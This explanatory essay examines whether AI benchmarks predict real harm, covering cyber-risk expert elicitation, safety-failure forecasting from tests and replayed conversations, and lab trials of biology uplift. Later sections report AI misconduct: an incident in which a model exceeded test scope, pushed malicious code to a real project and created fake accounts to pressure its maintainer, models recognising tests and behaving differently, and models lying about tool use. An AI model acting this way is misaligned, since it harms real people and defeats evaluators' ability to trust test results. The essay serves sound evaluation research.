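In the sixth step, a computer combines the estimates by simulation. In each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Many runs produce a spread of possible annual losses. Using one expert per run keeps each expert's estimates together, since someone who expects AI to bring in many new attackers may also expect it to make each attack more damaging. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) takes a similar approach, connecting cyber tests to risk thresholds through a network of linked probabilities.

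The spread reflects how unsure the experts are about the average loss, not how much losses would vary between a quiet year and a disastrous one. Murray and colleagues think the method probably underestimates risk where rare catastrophes account for much of the harm. The simulation also leaves out some connections between factors. For example, a higher chance of success would presumably attract more attackers.

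### A pilot with one step of one attack

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) describes an earlier pilot of a smaller version of this. In its scenario, a crime group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware on its systems, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group successfully creates and deploys the malware, assuming that the phishing has worked and that the group has full access to the model. They started from a 25% chance of success without a model, an estimate from professional forecasters in another study.

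The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% with the models of the time and to 40–65% with a model that saturates Cybench. Here "saturates" meant solving a task that took the fastest human team five and a half hours. Four of the 40 Cybench tasks took longer, including one that took 24 hours.

To see what such a change is worth in dollars, the other factors need values. Suppose there are 50 groups, each makes 10 attempts a year, every other part of the attack has a combined 40% chance of success, and each success costs $200,000. All of these numbers are invented. Only the malware figures come from the pilot:

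| Chance of successful malware | Successful attacks a year | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (no model) | 50 × 10 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 50 | $10 million |
| 40% (saturated, low end) | 50 × 10 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 80 | $16 million |
| 65% (saturated, high end) | 50 × 10 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 130 | $26 million |

A model that saturates Cybench would thus add between $6 million and $16 million in harm a year. This estimate assumes that the other factors don't change, which is unlikely. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the total would be about five times as large.

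The experts seem to agree less than the range of 40–65% suggests. For the hardest task, the published table lists five final estimates: 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. Their average is 58%, at least 12 points from any of them. In the example above, the first two experts would expect losses of about $15 million and the other three $28–30 million.

The experts' views split along the lines of their two discussion groups. One group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a great deal. The other thought that contest tasks are isolated, well-defined puzzles, while real malware development involves many messy, connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The researchers had placed colleagues from the same organisation in different groups, so the groups weren't divided by employer. Five experts are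 too few to show whether the discussions produced the split or people with similar views were grouped together by chance.

The question stated what the model could do, but the two sides disagreed about what that capability implies outside the benchmark. Kane calls this inference extrapolation in his account of validity. The elicitation produces a number for the inference but doesn't test it. Murray and colleagues similarly conclude that more capture-the-flag tests won't settle the matter and that researchers need evaluations closer to the real activity.

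The researchers report other weaknesses in the pilot. The experts had 15 minutes per task, including discussion. They all saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said this made them feel they should raise their estimate each time. The researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. The experts also wanted to know how good the victim's defences were and how long the criminals had, details that could change an answer considerably.

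### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The later study covered whole attacks and estimated losses at two levels of AI capability. The "current" level matched the best results available in October 2025, which were 55% of tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. At the "saturated" level, a model can reliably do every task on both benchmarks. The table compares the estimated risk at the current level with the estimated risk without AI help.

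| Attack | Attacker | Estimated risk with current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Lone amateur | Higher (largest rise) |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three people | Higher |
| Stealing login details to sell | One to three people | Higher |
| Flooding a company's website with traffic | About ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | About ten professionals | Higher |
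| Ransomware against large firms | About ten professionals | Lower |
| Sabotage of a smaller power utility | Leading cyber institution | Higher |
| Sabotage of a major power utility | Leading cyber institution | Higher |
| Espionage | Top state operation | Lower |

Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and the estimates were higher still at the saturated level. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others the chance of success or the damage. There was no clear pattern of AI helping amateurs more than professionals. The largest rise was for phishing, the kind of attack for which Cybench and BountyBench scores are least informative. The stated reasons for this rise were that models write convincing personal emails and gather information about targets. These reasons are plausible, but neither score depends much on those abilities.

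All nine scenarios assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the model and that defenders don't respond with new measures. Murray and colleagues say they could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the model's safeguards, but they left it out because determined users could still do so. A refusal test could help estimate that factor if it measured resistance to persistent attackers. In the invented malware example, safeguards that kept three quarters of the groups from using the model would cut the added loss at the high end from $16 million to $4 million.

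Human experts provided estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Some of the greater disagreement about quantities is unavoidable, because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

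A few answers were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks. The researchers also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might hope if they knew their peers disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the experts were right, because the group's average could be far from the truth.

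### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, produced the estimates by simulating five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible values. Eliciting estimates from human experts takes weeks or months, so using the model made it feasible to cover nine scenarios.

Both human and simulated experts estimated the small-firm ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps can compound because the factors are multiplied together. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, their product would be less than 3% of the correct figure.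 The actual gap was smaller, but in some places the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was still more than ten times the simulated one.

The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the humans' did, perhaps only because all five simulated experts were versions of one language model. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable model. They were told that this model could also do all the easier tasks, so a lower estimate makes little sense unless the ranking of the tasks is wrong.

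Before relying on simulated experts, SaferAI ran some checks. In one, it estimated how much a model would help attackers, first from the model's Cybench score and then from its BountyBench score. The two estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, which suggests the method is consistent, but a consistently wrong estimator could agree just as closely. Another check compared simulated experts with two groups of human experts. The simulated experts closely matched one group in their reasoning and in the trend of their estimates, and they were sceptical that a model that only does well at capture-the-flag tasks would help real attackers much. Human experts in the pilot were deeply divided on this question, so using simulated experts for eight scenarios comes close to adopting the sceptics' view.

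The two apparent falls in risk, for espionage and for ransomware against large firms, show how the estimation method can affect a result. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would slow these attackers down or mislead them. That could be true of experts using a mediocre tool, but a top intelligence agency could decline to use it, and the simulated experts acknowledged that such an attacker would limit the problem.

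Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities, they calculate the average of an expert's distribution from its lowest value $a$, most likely value $m$ and highest value $b$:

$$\text{mean}=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million, but could be as low as $0.5 million or as high as $13.5 million. The mean is then $3 million. Now suppose a simulated expert predicts that AI makes no difference and keeps the most likely value at $1 million, but gives a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million. The mean falls to $1 million. The narrower range has cut the estimated risk by two thirds, even though the simulated expert predicted no change. The simulated experts often narrowed ranges in this way where the baseline was lopsided.

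The same thing happened to individual factors in at least three scenarios where the total still rose. The seven increases may therefore be understated. Comparisons between scenarios are also unreliable, because the distortion is largest where the baseline is most lopsided.

Murray and colleagues describe the exact figures as illustrations rather than forecasts, and advise against using them for decisions. They think the results could still help with relative questions, such as which defences to prioritise. That seems reasonable within one scenario, where a defender might learn which part of an attack AI is most likely to make easier, but less so for ranking scenarios. Some critics go further and doubt that such numbers mean anything when experts don't agree on how the harm would come about. The researchers reply that precise figures at least let people see where they disagree, which a phrase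 like "significant risk" does not.

### A reviewer and three false estimates

Murray and colleagues tested their process for reviewing baseline figures. They changed three of the 12 probabilities in a ransomware scenario, rewrote the supporting reasons to match, and sent the scenario to one of their expert reviewers.

| Part of the attack | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
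| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle for the attacker |

He objected to all three, and each time his comment pointed back towards the original. So he read the scenario carefully and didn't simply approve it. This matters because a reviewer given a finished document can easily be swayed by the numbers already in it.

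The test was fairly gentle, though, because the researchers had warned him that the scenario might contain false values. Two of his three comments were mild, considering that one figure had been raised from 50% to near certainty. His suggested 60% for running malicious code is closer to the original than to the false value, but still too high by comparison with the original, and he might have suggested a lower figure if he had first seen 50%. The published log covers only the three altered estimates, so it doesn't show whether he would have objected just as readily to genuine ones.

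More importantly, the test measured agreement between the reviewer and the research team. If both had learned from the same inaccurate industry reports, he would still have caught the false values and approved original estimates that were wrong. Murray and colleagues had noted beside each of the three original estimates that the source material was weak. A test of accuracy would need evidence that doesn't depend on the experts' judgment, such as a success rate measured in a realistic exercise. The researchers hope to publish predictions before trials of AI-assisted hacking and then compare them with the results.

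### Whether models have reached the "saturated" level

According to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's cyber tests, Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task it was given at the first attempt. It was given 35 of the 40 tasks, because the other five caused technical problems for the testers. The summary reports the same score for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But AI World, a news site, reports that Opus 4.6 reached about 100% when allowed 30 tries per task, which would be a weaker result than the nine successes in ten that SaferAI requires. The two accounts agree about Mythos Preview. AI World also quotes Anthropic as calling the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression".

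BountyBench is less clear-cut. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system built around language models that detected 44 of 46 software vulnerabilities from the benchmark, or 96%. The best detection rate its developers could find in earlier work was 20%. But this is a specialised system rather than a model on its own, and BountyBench also tests whether models can exploit and patch the vulnerabilities they find. A result on another benchmark suggests that exploitation isn't much of an obstacle. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists a score of 93% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications.

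So the saturated condition holds for Cybench, apart from the five untested tasks, and for the detection part of BountyBench if an attacker has a system like Antiproof. It probably holds for the rest, though nobody seems to have published a full set of scores. The figures that Murray and colleagues calculated for a future level of AI now apply to an attacker with unrestricted access to the best models.

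That makes the predictions testable sooner than the researchers may have expected. One of their ransomware models implies that once AI saturates BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both encrypt and steal data, enough for security companies to notice. Records of real attacks can be used to check this, but so far the evidence is mixed. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026 but that the time from disclosure to attack hadn't noticeably changed.

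Once a benchmark is saturated, the method also can't use it as an indicator, because a stronger successor will get the same perfect score and therefore the same estimate of harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overhyped* explains that early comparisons between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 relied on nearly saturated benchmarks, which hid that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

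Harder tests exist. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 25% on ExploitGym with a two-hour limit and 35% with six hours, according to the same comparison that lists its CVE-Bench score. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests models for leading developers, released a benchmark in June covering tasks such as reaching a restricted network. But switching to a new benchmark means questioning the experts again from the start, because their answers concern particular tasks. Murray and colleagues estimate that a single scenario takes specialists up to a month of part-time work. By comparison, the best Cybench score rose from 55% to about 100% in roughly four months.

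## Do test scores predict how a model behaves in use?

SaferAI had to rely on experts because attackers rarely publish their results. But developers usually have records of everyday failures, such as a chatbot writing hateful text or lying about having finished a task, so they can compare the failure rate among real users with the rate they expected from their tests. OpenAI has published such a comparison, and other researchers have proposed ways to estimate the real rate from test results.

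### Adjusting for how common requests are

The correction that Yu and colleagues propose, failure rate times prevalence, gives these results for all four of their categories. The refusal rates are Claude 3 Haiku's on AIR 2024, a safety benchmark, and the prevalences again come from WildChat:

| Category | Requests refused | Share of conversations | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
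| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.022 × 0.0005 × 100,000 = 1.1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.049 × 0.0014 × 100,000 = 6.9 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.152 × 0.0079 × 100,000 = 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 0.194 × 0.0593 × 100,000 = 1,150 |

The last two rows correct an error in the main published table, which swaps the refusal rates and results between violence and sexual content, but not the prevalences. Using the correct pairing from an appendix, the expected exposure is about 1.2 per 1,000 queries for violence and 11.5 per 1,000 for sexual content. The main table's inputs imply 1.5 and 9.

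In the benchmark, the model failed about nine times as often on sexual content as on self-harm. After the adjustment, the ratio is about a thousand to one.

The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's test items. Real requests may be milder than test items, or they may come late in a long conversation, when a refusal is less likely. The prevalences are uncertain too. WildChat's users got free access to older versions of ChatGPT by agreeing to the release of their conversations, which would deter people with something to hide. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this bias and claim only that even rough prevalences can change which failures look most important.

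The adjusted figure also ignores severity. Yu and colleagues sketch a way to include it, using copyright as the example because courts award damages for infringement. They multiply five numbers: a failure rate of 0.6% on copyright requests under attack, a 1% share of conversations that use a jailbreak, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, 3.65 million queries a year, and a typical award of $31,591. The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

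But the typical award is well below the average, because awards in Yu and colleagues' data range from hundreds of dollars to millions and a few huge ones pull the average up. If awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected cost is closer to $180,000. Yu and colleagues deliberately used the typical award to show an ordinary case, but for harms that are occasionally catastrophic, this choice can affect the estimated cost more than the failure rate does.

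Total exposure also depends on how widely a product is used. In an illustration by Yu and colleagues about American teenagers who consult chatbots after a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they assumed that it had 59% of the use and Claude had 3%. A health agency might want that total, but it wouldn't help a parent choose between the two.

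Even when it includes severity and popularity, the adjustment is still a poor guide to rare, determined attackers. It also misses harm that develops through sustained interaction. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixed tests can't capture such harm.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a model passes every item in a test. Let $p$ be the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen use, and suppose the test consisted of $n$ independent, randomly chosen uses. The chance of seeing no failures is then $(1-p)^n$. By the usual 95% standard, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

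$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996.

After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be 3 in 10,000. For a product with 100 million uses a day, that would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the test can't show it. Bringing the bound down to one failure a day would take 300 million clean trials. (The same arithmetic determines how many miles a self-driving car must cover before a clean record means much.)

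Even this bound is often too low. If the 10,000 trials were 500 prompts run 20 times each, and each prompt either always fails or never does, the testers have only 500 independent observations. The bound then rises to 0.6%, or 600,000 failures a day.

Test items are rarely a random sample of real use. Testers write difficult items or reuse prompts that earlier models failed on, which tends to make the failure rate higher than it would be among ordinary users. But they can only write items for problems they have thought of, which tends to make it lower. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel. A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate for further items of the same kind, but the rate in real use may be different.

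A failure rate is also an average, so two very different models can have the same one. One model might fail 1% of the time on every request, while another always fails on 1% of requests and never on the rest. If testers run each request once, both models score about 99%. If they run each request ten times and count only those passed every time, the first model's score drops to about 90% and the second's stays at 99%.

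The difference matters outside the test. Someone who sends the first model the same forbidden request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, whichever request it is. Repeating most requests to the second model doesn't help, but anyone who finds one that works can share it, and it will work for everyone.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses differences between queries to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. For each query, the paper estimates an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that a model almost always refuses may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing that behaviour. The paper then examines how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

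Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for things like record floods, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate both from the ten most dangerous queries in the test set and then extend the curve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. A test that ran 1,000 queries once each would probably not elicit the behavior. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst query in 10,000 would therefore elicit the behavior about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the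 time.

To check the method, the researchers had a language model generate up to 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all settings, including those with smaller test sets, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large, although most involved tiny probabilities. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

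Most of these forecasts were for the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term from the instructions. Forecasts in this experiment were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The researchers also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer across many queries can be high even when no single query reliably produces one, as with the first of the two imaginary models above.

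With a forecast accurate to within a factor of ten, a developer can distinguish a failure expected in the first week from one expected in the first decade. But the test queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same generator, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to refusals. Jones and colleagues expect the curve to extend to billions of queries, which is plausible, but they tested it over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase.

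### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI uses real conversations instead of writing test items. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers graded its real conversations in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

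These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

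Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The replays predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

For a release decision, the direction of change may matter more than the exact rate. When the real rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7. With smaller changes included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16. The first comparison is more favorable to the replays, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot.

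A harder test compares the replays with a forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but no better overall on the scoring rule the researchers had chosen in advance. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially. So the replays are mostly useful for warning of changes, and a developer releasing a minor update might do about as well by using last month's figures.

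Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between their replay software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the estimate applies to successive versions of one chatbot, and a product with new abilities would attract new kinds of use.

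The same grader produced both the forecasts and the measured rates, so any misbehaviour it misses is absent from both. The data also excluded business customers, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their conversations, and someone planning a crime might well prefer one of those options.

Outsiders can't repeat the exercise with OpenAI's private data, so the researchers tried it with WildChat. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. This somewhat supports using WildChat for rough estimates like those of Yu and colleagues. In OpenAI's real traffic, sexual content was also a much more common failure than self-harm, but about 30 times as common rather than a thousand. The two ratios needn't match, because the models and definitions differ.

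Rare failures can be missed even with this much data. The researchers also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's real use and found none. By the 3/n rule, that would put the rate of any new kind below about 0.4 per 100,000. They claimed only that the rate was below 2.9 per 100,000, because they trusted their automated audit to notice a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours. At 100 million uses a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur nearly 2,900 times a day. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, but would happen about ten times a day at that volume of use.

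### When a model can tell it is being tested

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. To take an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it treats a situation as a test and 20% of the time otherwise. If it treats 99% of tests and 5% of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in about 1.2% of tests and 19% of real conversations.

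Models can recognise tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seem to have been enough for it to identify the tests. Recognising a test when asked is different from acting on that recognition, and the model mentioned being tested for alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) less often when unprompted. It did so in its reasoning in 27% of runs on tests for scheming and 0.02% of real conversations.

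A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code, but the attack failed. The model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

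Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode for AISI with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope when they asked it directly. When they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. Only an added section telling it not to attack made much difference, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A tester who ran that version once would have had an 88% chance of seeing no attack.

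Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they stated that attacking would harm real people. These models would have scored well on a benchmark made of direct questions, and the scores would have been badly misleading about how they behaved. The same problem affects any test that asks a model what it would do and treats the answer as a forecast.

Like other tests, the replays are hard to interpret because models may suspect that the situation is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. The maintainer in the replays really was simulated, but Mythos 5 often reached this conclusion by bad reasoning. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many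 human programmers also use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found, from any of the models, favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would presumably have gone both ways.

Newer models did better, though it isn't clear why. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in AISI's replays, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models between 0% and 13%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models did better because they were better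 trained or because they recognised the test. The attack rates alone can't settle this, because the models would behave well in a test in either case.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because some models' reasoning also describes real situations as simulated. A developer therefore can't dismiss a failure just because the model's reasoning described the harm as simulated.

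More realistic tests would also make good results more informative. Realism is difficult to achieve for agents because a convincing replay has to include the files, websites and error messages that the agent would have encountered. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate these for OpenAI's internal coding agents. When another model was shown a real ending and a simulated one, it at first mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original code, past tool responses and other context, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The judge was GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might still notice the difference.

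## Do biology benchmarks predict what novices can do in a laboratory?

OpenAI could check its forecasts against real conversations because the tests and the product both produce text. Predictions about laboratory work are harder to check because a model can only give advice, and a person has to carry it out. AI companies worry that their models could help people with little training make biological weapons, and they have relied heavily on question-and-answer tests to judge how likely that is. A study that put 153 novices in a laboratory in the summer of 2025 gives the most direct evidence so far of what those tests predict.

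### Scores on a computer

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed one of the most widely used tests, the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who took the test, even though they were answering questions in their own specialties. Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, starts from this result in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

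The experts averaged only about 22%, partly because the scoring is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. Someone with a 74% chance of judging each statement correctly, independently of the others, would get all five right on a five-statement question 22% of the time. The low average therefore doesn't mean that the experts misjudged most statements. By the same arithmetic, a model that scores 61% would judge about 91% of statements correctly.

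Newer models score well above experts. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all 13 models scored between 48% and 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar test of laboratory knowledge, compared with 31% for experts. Righetti points out in the METR essay that companies can therefore no longer use low scores to help rule out danger, which leaves open how much the models help a novice.

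Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether AI models help novices with biology tasks that can be done on a computer. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, recruited two groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from six tests, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, with science backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one longer task each, either with or without models.

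Novices' accuracy rose about three and a half times with models, from about 5% to over 17%. This is a large effect, but Zhang and colleagues overstate it as "4.16 times more accurate", because their figure compares odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rather than accuracy. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%. The comparison slightly favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

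Novices did better with models on every test except Long-Form Virology, where they scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. If so, some of the models' value on other tests came from finding the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions on this test, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence either way.

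Models working alone often beat novices who had models to help them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices scored 25.3%. A model's own score therefore overstates how well novices do with its help, even on the same questions. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, but a few participants had found some of those questions posted online.

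Only ten people answered most of the tests, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Some participants had evaluated language models before and may have been better at using them than most novices. Participants only had to give answers on a screen, so the tasks did not show whether they could make an experiment work.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects, so some already knew biology from their courses.

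Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the assignment. They then had 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available partway through.

Participants attempted five tasks. Three of them, the core tasks, represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers set the goals and supplied the equipment but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out what to do and which materials to ask for. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

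Four people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
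| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

People with models succeeded about four fifths as often as people without them (5.2% versus 6.6%, a risk ratio of 0.79). This suggests that the models slightly reduced success, but if just two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, suggesting a slight benefit.

The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without models is 6.6%, the rate with them could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 17%. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

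The trial was so insensitive because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. The results are strong evidence against an increase that large, but they don't rule out that the model moderately helped or moderately hindered participants.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that the effects on different tasks are related, and allowed for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. But other versions of the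 model gave similar pooled estimates, and the pooled analysis uses information that a count of nine finishers leaves out.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The group with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. These steps aren't independent evidence, because a person who never starts a task is counted as missing from all its later steps, so a single early advantage shows up many times. Getting further through a task is also only a proxy for finishing it, and may not lead to more people finishing.

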